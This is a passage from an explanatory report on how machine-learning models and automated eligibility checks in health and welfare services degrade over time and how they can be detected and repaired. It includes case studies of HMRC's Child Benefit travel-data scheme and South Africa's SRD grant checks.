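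Some models decline less. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using records up to 2017 at one and 2018 at the other. They tested the models on each later year up to 2021. The AUC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, even during the pandemic. For kidney injury at the first hospital, it was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021.

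At the same hospital, the sepsis model flagged more patients over time even though its AUC stayed stable. It flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Staff would have had about ten flagged patients to check for each one with sepsis, up from seven. The researchers think this was probably because patient records had grown longer and gave the model more to react to. Sepsis alerts stayed level at the other hospital. The study used past records, and several of its authors work for Dedalus, a health-software company, so independent tests of the same models in live use would be stronger evidence.

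The pandemic worsened predictions more at a university hospital in Munich. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on about 100,000 cases from 2014 to 2019 to predict which patients would die in hospital after surgery. The average AUC was 0.92 on patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 on patients from April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate was about 1% in both periods, so a change in the base rate cannot be the cause, whereas it largely was for the veterans' score.

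The April and May group included only 22 deaths, and all 269 models were tested on the same 22, so the result is less certain than the number of models suggests. Still, the drop was large, and the team could not prevent it by giving recent cases more weight, training on only the last six months of 2019, or rescaling the inputs. Very recent training data don't make a model better prepared for a sudden event that those data don't contain.

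The two German studies do not necessarily conflict. The Munich team tested its models on the two months when hospitals were postponing planned operations, whereas Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested theirs on whole years. Poor performance in spring may not show up in a yearly average, which is a reason not to rely on annual reviews alone to check a public system.

### Chatbots and the training cutoff

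All these models produce a score or a category. Public bodies also put chatbots on their websites, and these go out of date differently. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The training cutoff is the date when that collection ends. Suppose the benefit agency's chatbot has a cutoff of December 2024 and the legislature raises the earnings limit from 800 to 1,000 in March 2025. Without another source of information, the chatbot will keep giving 800 as the limit.

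The declines that Holzinger and Colletti measured don't carry over to this case. They used pretrained language models to turn text into numbers for a small classifier, and they reported average performance over many texts. The chatbot's answer about the earnings limit becomes wrong on the day the new law takes effect, but its answers about unrelated matters may stay as accurate as before, so its average accuracy over all questions would hardly change.

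The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the official one, and it varies by subject. Suppose the limit had gone up in October 2024 instead, two months before the collection ended. By December there might have been a dozen web pages with the new figure and thousands with the old one, including old leaflets that nobody had taken down. A model trained on this mixture may well still produce 800. It would more easily pick up a change of prime minister in the same month, because so many new documents would mention it. Changes to benefit rules, particularly local ones, get much less coverage.

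The usual remedy is retrieval. When someone asks a question, the software first searches a set of current documents, then passes the best-matching extracts to the language model along with the question, and the model composes an answer from both. This can correct the earnings limit the same day, without retraining, if the agency has updated its page and the search finds it. But the model's parameters don't change, so if the new law also changed what counts as earnings and the extract gives only the new limit, the model may fill the gap with the old definition. The search can also return last year's leaflet, in which case the chatbot gives an outdated answer supported by an official document.

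A chatbot with access to official pages can still get the rules wrong. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners, and intended it to draw on the city's own web pages. In March 2024, reporters from the news site The Markup asked it about local rules and received answers that would have led owners to break the law. It said that a shop could refuse cash and that an employer could take a share of workers' tips. The city had required shops to accept cash since 2020, before the chatbot launched, so newer documents alone would not have fixed that error.

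A public service can also change because many organisations use a language model over the internet, and the company that runs it can change it. If that company replaces the model, adjusts its filters or retires an old version, the same question may get a different answer the next day, even though the agency has changed neither its documents nor its instructions. The agency's earlier tests were then done on a model it no longer uses. If the supplier allows it, the agency can stay on one dated version, which keeps the behaviour steadier until the supplier withdraws that version but also keeps the old training cutoff.

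### Estimating the decline in advance

An agency can use its own files to estimate roughly how fast a model will get worse. The developers of the benefit-review model had files from 2021 to 2023, so they could have trained one version on the 2021 files alone and tested it on the two later years. Vela and colleagues recommend using such tests to choose between models. If two candidates start out equally accurate and one loses 2 points in a year while the other loses 6, the agency has a good reason to choose the first.

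Such a test only covers changes like those in the files. If the Veterans Health Administration had run one in the spring of 2019, once it knew the outcomes for its December 2018 scores, it would have forecast no decline. Precision for the first three years of scores was 18.3%, 18.7% and 18.5%. But over the next two years, precision fell by more than 4 percentage points.

Some declines are easier to predict because their cause is known. If an agency has a good estimate of the new base rate, and the model's recall and false positive rate have held steady, it can calculate the new precision from the formula in the first section. It also knows the day a new law takes effect, so it knows when a chatbot without the new text will start giving wrong answers. Both predictions require information about the change itself, which the agency could not get from the model's age.

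These results don't fit any general rate of decline, such as a percentage lost per year. The convolutional networks got worse or better with age depending on the year their training stopped, and the number of sepsis alerts rose by almost half at one hospital and not at all at another. There is even less evidence about welfare systems, since none of these studies includes one. The British department's assessment of its model for benefit advances covers a single year, and only a second assessment of the same unchanged model could show whether it was getting worse.

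## Why failures are hard to correct without new data

To correct a failing model, an agency has to notice the failure, find the cause, make a repair and check that it works. Each step needs information that the original training data don't contain. Sometimes the text of a new law is enough, but often staff have to check hundreds or thousands of recent claims.

The most useful new information is a label, which is the correct answer for a case, such as an official's finding that a claim was incorrect. Staff have to spend time producing labels, whereas new inputs come with every claim and require no extra work. It therefore matters a lot how well an agency can correct failures using inputs alone.

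### What inputs cannot reveal

In the earlier example of the higher earnings limit, if the same sorts of people go on claiming, with the same earnings, rents and households, the records from after the change look just like those from before it. But the correct answer has changed for people who earn between 800 and 1,000.

Let T be any quantity the agency calculates from these records, such as the average rent, the share of claims above the threshold or the number of scores close to it. The parameters are fixed, so the scores also depend only on the records. If P(X) is the same before and after the new law, so is the distribution of T, and an alarm based on T goes off no more often than before. Solozobov (2026) gives this argument for fraud and credit models in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*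 (2026) proves a closely related theorem for models that rank shares. It shows that under strict concept shift, no measure built only from the scores the paper studies can do better than chance.

The same reasoning rules out repairing the model without new data. If two agencies receive identical records, one under the old law and one under the new, a program that adjusts a model using only those records would give both agencies the same adjusted model. The two laws require opposite answers for a claimant who earns 900, so the model would be wrong at one of the agencies. More records of the same kind or a cleverer program would not help.

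Solozobov illustrates the point with 1.37 million loans made through the American lender Lending Club from 2008 to 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored the later ones, while four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of a year's loans without changing the borrowers' details. None of the monitors' readings changed in any year. They could not have changed, because the monitors did not use the outcomes, so the result is an illustration and not independent evidence.

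Solozobov also suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal concept drift. If the models are fixed, this conflicts with the proof, because the rate of disagreement is also calculated from the records. Disagreement helps only if the inputs have changed too, or if one of the models was trained on newer labels.

In practice, the inputs often change too. A higher limit would attract new applicants who earn 900, so the agency would see more such records. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls a change in both the inputs and the correct answers mixture drift, and says it is detectable without labels. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that input monitors assume the inputs and the correct answers often change together. But even when they do, the new applicants' records show only that something has changed, not that earlier applicants who earn 900 are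 now entitled to the benefit.

The agency would know about a new law without a monitor. The proof matters more for changes that nobody announces, such as a new type of fraud.

### Alarms that go off while the model still works

Input monitors also raise alarms about changes that do no harm. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category at two dates:

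PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Many companies treat a population stability index above 0.2 as drift. Suppose households of five or more rise from 10% to 30% of claimants. The index is 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.1) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, which counts as drift. But if large households make mistakes as often as small ones, and the model gives household size almost no weight, its error rates may not change. Vela and colleagues likewise found that the same change in the data can ruin one model and barely affect another.

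Significance tests can be even more sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 50,000 records in each sample, a gap of less than one percentage point can be significant at the usual 5% level. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but no difference mattered in practice.

A model can improve while its inputs shift, so an agency that switches it off because of the shift could lose it when it is working unusually well. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for tracking such shifts and applies it to 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. The wording of the dispatchers' notes changed noticeably in March 2020, and the researchers have not yet established why. Yet models that used those notes to predict whether a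 life was at risk did unusually well on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers think this is because lockdown left fewer kinds of emergency to tell apart.

An alarm that is always on is no more useful. In Solozobov's loan data, before any tampering, the combined alarm score reached its maximum in 2012 and stayed there until 2018. Adding heavy random noise to three of the inputs changed it in only one of the ten years. The test was harsh because it compared every year with 2008, but it shows why an agency needs to update the reference period as well as the threshold.

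Better detectors take the model into account. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) count how many cases fall in the region where a classifier is uncertain. They report far fewer false alarms than with monitors that track only the inputs. Their method might not raise an alarm over the rise in large households, but it still can't detect a change in the law that leaves the inputs unchanged.

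Drift detectors are also hard to evaluate. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that the time when drift occurred in real data is usually unknown, so it inserts artificial drift into seven real data streams. This tests the detectors on changes the researchers chose.

Labels make it possible to detect drift, but it can still go unnoticed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the connection between drift and a model's error as "rather vague". Suppose one new rule makes 100 wrong flags correct, and another makes 100 correct flags wrong. Precision stays the same, although the correct answer has changed for 200 claims. A manager planning staffing might reasonably ignore this, but it matters to the people who made those claims.

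### Correct answers that come late or never

*STUDD* (2021) notes that labels often arrive too late to be useful, if at all, and that cost may limit an organisation to labelling only some cases. According to Solozobov, outcomes take 30 to 180 days to become known in payment fraud and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Suppose the benefit agency receives 10,000 claims a month and a review takes three months. The rule change in the earlier example, which made 240 flags wrong in every 10,000 claims, would produce 720 wrong flags before the agency finished reviewing the first of them.

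Early signals can shorten the wait for new data. Payment companies monitor customer disputes, and a benefit agency could monitor appeals. But people who appeal are not typical of everyone who receives a wrong decision, so appeals are more useful for detecting a problem than for estimating how common it is.

The benefit agency checks only the claims its model flags, so it never learns the correct answer, or label, for the rest. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

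The developers of the benefit-review model could count the 100 incorrect claims it missed only because officials had checked every test file. In normal use, the agency could still calculate precision from the flagged claims, but it would not know about the 100 that the model missed. If the developers retrained the model on the checked claims alone, incorrect claims would make up 30% of the training data instead of 5%. If they counted every unchecked claim as correct, the old model's recall would appear to be 100%.

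A retrained model can then miss the same errors. Suppose some landlords and tenants start overstating rents, which makes another 200 in every 10,000 claims incorrect, and the model flags only 10 of these. If the developers count unchecked claims as correct, the new training data will contain 190 overstated rents marked "correct" and 10 marked "incorrect". The retrained model will probably give such claims low scores too, and the next set of files will again contain few of them marked "incorrect". *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses a related problem with arrests, which depend on the neighbourhood as well as on what people did.

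Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If officials check one in ten claims of some type, each checked claim counts ten times. But if a model uses a strict threshold, claims that score below it are never checked, and no weight can make up for having no examples. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the selection. It proposes filling part of the gap with decisions that experts make consistently. That seems risky for the overstated rents, since officials may be consistent because they have all overlooked the same thing.

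Differences between decision-makers offer a better solution. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, whose outcomes are known. It removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the rate at which the remaining defendants failed to return to court with the rate among those the stricter judge released. A benefit agency could try this if one office checked far more claims than the others and the offices had similar claimants, but it would still learn nothing about claims that no office checks.

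*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. It reports more accurate predictions and no remaining algorithmic discrimination by its own measure. Selective labels can therefore sometimes be corrected for, but an agency whose model alone decides which claims to check lacks this near-random variation in decisions.

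Random checks of unflagged claims, like those the British department makes, supply the missing labels, but they take a lot of work when errors are rare. About 1.2% of the claims that the benefit-review model leaves unflagged are incorrect, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 incorrect claims. If the model started to miss twice as many, the same sample would contain about 23. Reviewers could not reliably detect that change from a much smaller sample.

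### Finding the cause

Once the agency knows something is wrong, it still has to find out whether the fault is in the case records, the parameters or the written rules. Checking individual claims can help. If an official finds that a flagged claimant lost the job listed in the register, the record is out of date. If the record is accurate and the claim is correct, the parameters are a more likely cause. If the software refuses payment to someone entitled to it under current law, a programmer should check the rules first.

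Statistical comparisons can also help, but the more informative ones need labels. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' library supports both kinds. One part compares inputs over time without using outcomes. Another compares inputs over time separately for positive and negative cases, which can show that the kind of person with a positive finding has changed.

In the couriers' case, labels might not be enough, because checks would show that many claims with irregular earnings are now correct, but not why. Someone would have to call the couriers or their employers to find out.

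### Repairs short of retraining

An agency has several options that don't require a new set of labelled training files.

| Repair | What it can fix | What the agency needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many wrong flags or missed claims, if the ranking is still good | The new base rate and the error rates at each threshold |
| Recalibration | Scores that no longer match actual rates | Recent labels, or the new base rate if the shift is pure label shift |
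| Reweighting | Covariate shift | Recent records, and old files about similar people |
| Hand-written exception | Concept drift with a known cause | The new rule, and a field that identifies the claims it affects |
| Rollback | A fault that an update introduced | Which update caused the fault, and a working earlier version |
| Switching off | Harm from the model's output, whatever the shift | Whether the replacement would do less harm |

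The easiest correction is to change the threshold. In the first section, precision fell from 30% to 17% when the base rate halved to 2.5%. At the lower base rate, that section's higher threshold would flag about 125 claims correctly and 293 wrongly. This would bring precision back to 30%, but the model would miss half of the incorrect claims.

Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score but not the order of the claims. Under pure label shift, the agency can do it with one multiplication:

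new odds = old odds × (new odds of the base rate / old odds of the base rate)

The odds of a probability *p* are p / (1 − p). When the base rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, a score of 30% becomes about 17%.

The agency can even estimate the new base rate without labels, as Lipton and colleagues showed. If *q* is the share of claims the model flags, and *r* and *f* are again its recall and false positive rate, then

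base rate = (q − f) / (r − f)

With recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, a flagged share of 11.75% gives a base rate of 2.5%. This doesn't contradict the proof about inputs, because the formula assumes that each kind of claim looks as it did before, and the inputs can't show whether that is true. In the earlier example of a rule change, the model still flagged 14.9% of claims after the true base rate had fallen from 7% to 4%. The formula would still give 7%, so an agency that relied on it would conclude that nothing needed correcting.

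Recalibration with recent labels doesn't need that assumption, but it can overcorrect. Rahman and Tabassum, who also used Lending Club loans, recalibrated a model every year on the previous year's outcomes. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates fell from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the results varied more from year to year than those of a model that wasn't recalibrated. The ranking of loans hardly changed, as one would expect.

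Reweighting gives more influence to old files that resemble current claims. The agency may have to compute the parameters again, but it can use findings it already has. In the earlier example, self-employed people rose from 10% to 40% of correct claims, so each of their files would get a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of two-thirds. Applying these weights to the old test files gives the correct false positive rate of 15% without staff checking any new claims. No similar method works for asylum seekers if the old files contain nobody like them.

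The natural response to a new law is to write exceptions by hand. For the higher earnings limit, a programmer could set the system not to flag a claim merely because its earnings fall between 800 and 1,000. That rule is hard to write because a score combines many facts. Exempting everyone in that band would be simpler, but the system would miss people in it who hide a second job. For the couriers, the programmer cannot write an exception until the agency starts to record pay dates.

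Rollback helps if a software update caused the fault. It rarely helps if the world has changed, because the earlier version was usually trained on even older data. Switching the model off is the most general remedy and needs the least diagnosis. Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend restricting or freezing automated use after an abrupt shift until users know that the system is safe again. However, someone still has to decide which claims to review in the meantime, and the previous method for doing so may have been worse than the model.

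### Adapting to recent records without labels

Machine learning researchers have also developed methods that use unlabelled recent cases to adapt a model to new conditions. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested several of these methods on the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Their neural networks predicted death, long stays, sepsis and the need for invasive ventilation. The performance of networks trained on records from 2008 to 2010 fell most in predicting sepsis, where the AUC dropped by 0.090.

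The researchers trained the adapted networks on labelled records from 2008 to 2016 and added 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019 without their outcomes. The adaptation methods push a network to represent old and recent patients in similar ways, in the hope that what it learned about the old patients also applies to the recent ones. The researchers trained the comparison network on the same labelled records in the ordinary way.

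On sepsis patients from 2017 to 2019, a representative adapted network had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for an ordinarily trained network. Both had a specificity of 0.68, meaning they correctly left 68% of patients without sepsis unflagged. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, each network missed 3 sepsis cases. The adapted network raised 28 false alarms and the ordinary one raised 29. The number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference.

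Adding the newer labelled records from 2011 to 2016 did improve the AUC, by up to 0.049 depending on the task. Networks trained on labelled records from 2017 to 2019 did better still on some tasks, by up to 0.071, but the researchers acknowledge that a hospital could not have had those labels when it needed the predictions. The study covers one hospital and one family of methods, so it doesn't show that unlabelled data are useless. But these methods make old and new inputs look alike, which cannot help much if the link between a patient's details and sepsis has changed.

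### Checking that a repair works

Testing a good repair on the original files can make it look like a failure. The new rule made 300 of the 700 incorrect claims correct. If the developers repair the model so that it no longer flags those 300 but still catches 320 of the 400 that are still incorrect, its recall is 80%. Measured against the old answers, its recall appears to be 46% (320 of 700). A manager who required every new version to pass the original test would reject the repaired model.

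Recent files may also be unrepresentative, for the same reason as bail records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. If the repaired benefit-review model flags claims that the old one did not, the agency has no findings on those claims. It has to check some of them before it can tell whether the new flags are right.

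### What retraining costs

Retraining with recent, representative labels can in principle deal with any of the shifts, but labelling takes a lot of staff time. If checking a claim takes an hour, replacing the benefit-review model's 50,000 training files would occupy about 30 people for a year. *Time to Retrain?* describes methods that reduce this work by selecting only the most informative cases for labelling. After a new law, staff may also have to revise old findings, unless the files record the reason for each finding clearly enough for a program to revise it.

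A retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built a system for supervising updates to medical AI and tested it on a sepsis model. When they added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records to the training data, the retrained model's sensitivity fell from 0.824 to 0.428. Its AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so someone checking only the AUC would probably have approved the model. The supervising system rejected it. The system's drift score also distinguished patients of one hospital from those of another without false alarms in batches of 500, though the researchers state that it detects only covariate shift.

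In medicine, a changed model may need renewed approval. Afdideh and colleagues describe how an American manufacturer can tell the Food and Drug Administration in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. Changes within an approved plan need no further submission. Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act likewise allows documented, predetermined changes without a new conformity assessment, but it remains unclear what counts as a "substantial modification". Such plans suit routine retraining but help less with an unexpected outcome if the repair needs something the plan left out, such as a new input field.

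The contract with the supplier can be another obstacle. If the supplier owns the training software and the parameters, the agency may be unable to retrain the model itself, even with plenty of recent findings. The contract then determines who pays for an update, how soon the supplier must deliver it and whether the agency may test it first.

Internal procedures can also delay updates. In *Scenario 6*, one of the cases the Australian government published as lessons for its agencies, a team built a model that sorted citizens' complaints with 85% accuracy. The model needed frequent retraining, but the IT department required extensive documentation and manual approval for even minor code changes. The department had no staff available to modernise the process, and the project stalled before release. Removing the approvals might not have been better, given what corrupted records did to the sepsis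 model.

### Retraining only when it is needed

The best evidence that these costs are manageable comes from Rahman and Tabassum. They used 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018, trained a model on the loans issued before 2010, and compared ways of maintaining it over the next nine years. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration.

| Policy | Average AUC | Cost in units |
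|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 45 |
| Act only after drift | 0.641 | 12 |

The selective policy measured how much the inputs had changed. It did nothing after small changes, recalibrated after moderate ones if the predicted rates had become inaccurate, and retrained after large ones. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. It cost 73% less than yearly retraining and kept about 62% of the improvement in AUC.

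The size of the saving is uncertain. One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units at the paper's assumed prices, and the figure of 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training, which the paper doesn't count for the model left alone. The researchers also chose the thresholds for action using results from all nine years, which no agency would have in advance. They wanted stability as well as low cost, and the selective policy's results varied least from year to year, but the policies' uncertainty ranges overlap.

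The experiment also leaves out the two problems with labels. It assumes the lender knows every outcome at the end of each year, although borrowers can take years to default. It includes only loans the lender granted, so it can't show how the model would do on applicants the lender turned down. The study has no data from a benefit agency, which would face both problems.

Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that a model needs constant retraining to stay useful. It doesn't show that an agency can do without new data, since the policy used each year's outcomes to choose between repairs and several years' outcomes to retrain the model. Correcting failures without new data is therefore hard but sometimes possible, because knowing how the law or the base rate has changed can be enough to make a repair.

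## Benefit payments stopped on incomplete or old records

Britain's tax authority, South Africa's social security agency and Australia's welfare department have all stopped, refused or reclaimed benefits on a large scale using simpler systems that had no trained model, so retraining could not correct them. These systems matched one set of records against another and applied rules that officials had written. The records or the rules can be wrong even when the software works as intended, and in these cases staff did little checking between the database and the decision.

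People sometimes call such systems AI anyway. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) uses the term for the South African system in its headline, but the article describes automated checks of bank accounts and government databases.

### Airline data and Child Benefit

Britain pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families through its tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom, but after the first claim HMRC may hear nothing more from a family until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find such families.

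Airlines send the Home Office their passengers' details before international flights. HMRC supplied a list of claimants, and the Home Office reported which ones appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The data record planned travel, so someone who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. At first, the data also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed there. HMRC knew the data had limitations, and the Home Office had advised against using the data alone to decide where somebody lived.

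HMRC therefore added a staff check when it ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced staff looked for these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which cover workers whose employers deduct their income tax. If a claimant still seemed to have a job in Britain, staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This removed 12% of the matches. The check required judgement, since a company pension or an international employer could make someone abroad look employed in Britain. It also could not help self-employed people, whom PAYE doesn't cover.

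HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining cases and immediately suspended each claimant's payments. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for the immediate suspensions. But the other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, were eligible and went without the money until they proved it.

### What changed before the rollout

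At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

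The travel data also changed unintentionally, from covering absences in the previous 12 months in the pilot to covering those in the previous five years in the rollout. HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. A flight taken four years ago is weak evidence of where someone lives now, and some of the claims were for children born after the supposed absence. According to the National Audit Office, the PAYE check might have caught such cases.

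HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The new version had 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC had not tested it. HMRC believes most claimants in the rollout received this version, but could not say how many.

The rollout began in August 2025. By October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every case. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where someone can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and cross the land border without leaving a record of coming home.

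HMRC says its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But without the PAYE records, those staff had little besides the match to indicate where a claimant lived.

### How many of the claimants were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using HMRC's unaudited figures from April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
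| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 2,245 ineligible claims were 54% of all matches investigated and 61% of enquiries opened. The percentages differ because the pilot opened no enquiry into people whom the PAYE check had already cleared. In the rollout, HMRC made that check only after opening the enquiries, so 54% is the fairer figure to compare with the rollout's results.

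Counts of the eligible people who lost payments vary for a similar reason. The National Audit Office says in its press release that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to refer to the 8,829 in the table. But the 5,327 people cleared by the late PAYE check had also lost their payments in the meantime. The two groups add up to 14,156 people, or 59% of the total, the percentage given in a note to the same press release.

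Press figures can differ even more because they date from different times. Journalists began reporting on the scheme in mid-October 2025, when HMRC was still opening enquiries. By the end of December, HMRC had finished 93% of the cases that turned out to be eligible, but only 10% of those that turned out to be ineligible. Anyone who counted only finished cases then would have concluded that about 94% of claimants were eligible.

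The fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% is harder to explain. Moving the PAYE check cannot be the direct cause, because both percentages include the people it cleared. HMRC attributes the fall mainly to a decision, after problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. It adds that the rollout's PAYE check was less thorough than the pilot's and tended to favour claimants. If HMRC is right, some ineligible people kept their benefit, and the targeting may have worsened less than the percentages suggest.

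The National Audit Office agrees that the telephone process probably made eligibility easier to confirm. But the five-year window could also have lowered the share by including people who had returned long before. The pilot's figure may be too high, because HMRC ended payments to claimants who didn't reply, some of whom were probably eligible. The National Audit Office did not examine individual claims, so its figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

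### The repair and the savings

HMRC learned of the problem mostly from telephone calls. Its performance measures tracked how many claims were ineligible and how much money it had saved, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. Calls from people under enquiry rose from early October, and by the middle of the month HMRC realised it had to act. It still opened another 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, before stopping at the end of the month.

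HMRC introduced its fixes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It brought back a simplified PAYE check and by mid-November had used it to restore 5,327 payments. It also set up a dedicated telephone team, gave claimants four more weeks to send evidence, apologised, and offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. The temporary staff learned the simplified check within weeks, which suggests HMRC could have kept some version of it from the start.

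The repairs were quick, but HMRC could not say how long claimants had waited on average for their money. It cites few complaints and only £3,200 in total compensation, paid to 51 people, as evidence about claimants' experience. This evidence is weak because many people who lose a few weeks' benefit will not complain or gather proof of their loss.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected for the year. It assumed that about 9,500 claims were ineligible, which works out at roughly £6,300 each. In its original plan, HMRC assumed nearly the same amount per claim but more than twice as many ineligible claims. The £60 million does not subtract the cost of the scheme and its repairs, which HMRC has yet to work out. The sum is still substantial, and the National Audit Office encourages HMRC to keep trying such methods.

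The savings did not depend on suspending payments immediately, because a month of Child Benefit for one child is worth about £117, or 2% of the estimated saving on an ineligible claim. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, in small weekly batches, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending anything. It also restored the PAYE check at the start of the process and added travel data from ferries and the Channel Tunnel.

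### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help for unemployed adults during the coronavirus pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about US$23, to adults whose income is below 624 rand a month. The South African Social Security Agency takes applications only online and checks them automatically. It looks for applicants in government databases, including those of taxpayers, students receiving financial aid and people registered for unemployment insurance. It also asks banks how much money applicants received that month.

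The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, Judge Twala declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government does not update them regularly. People stay on the lists of students or workers after they have left, and the agency would refuse applicants on these lists without checking whether the entry was still correct. The government had argued that applicants should keep their own details up to date. Twala called this "absurd", since the databases belong to the government.

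The bank check had a different fault. Its information was recent, but it counted any deposit as income. An applicant who received 700 rand on behalf of a neighbour without a bank account would go over the limit and lose that month's grant. Twala held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support counts only if it is regular and the recipient has a legal right to it.

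Appeals could not correct either kind of error, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. If the agency refused someone because of an old student record, she could appeal but could not send proof that she had left college. The government conceded in court that this process was too narrow, and Twala struck out the restriction.

Nobody has established how many eligible people the checks excluded. The applicants cited a 2021 report by researchers who had been told that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. The report suggested that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, but the High Court did not adopt that figure as a finding. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in the later court appeal, the applicants referred to a database error rate of 33% and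 a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The 99% doesn't show how often the agency was wrong, since an appeal panel that sees only the original information will usually reach the original decision.

Approved applications fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The April regulations lowered the income limit from 595 rand to 350, and the total number of applications fell by almost half, so the Wits University article goes too far in attributing the decline in recipients to the updated digital application process.

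The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for such a large programme. It said that a wider appeal process would correct mistakes and that a narrower definition of income would cost up to 60 billion rand more a year. Twala accepted that a grant this large needs protection against fraud, but found that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million.

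If that finding stands, the exclusions were deliberate policy, not an unexpected outcome in the sense used here. The government disputes the ruling, and the grant has not been changed on the basis of the High Court's orders while the appeal continues (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026).

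### Robodebt and a rule that was wrong from the start

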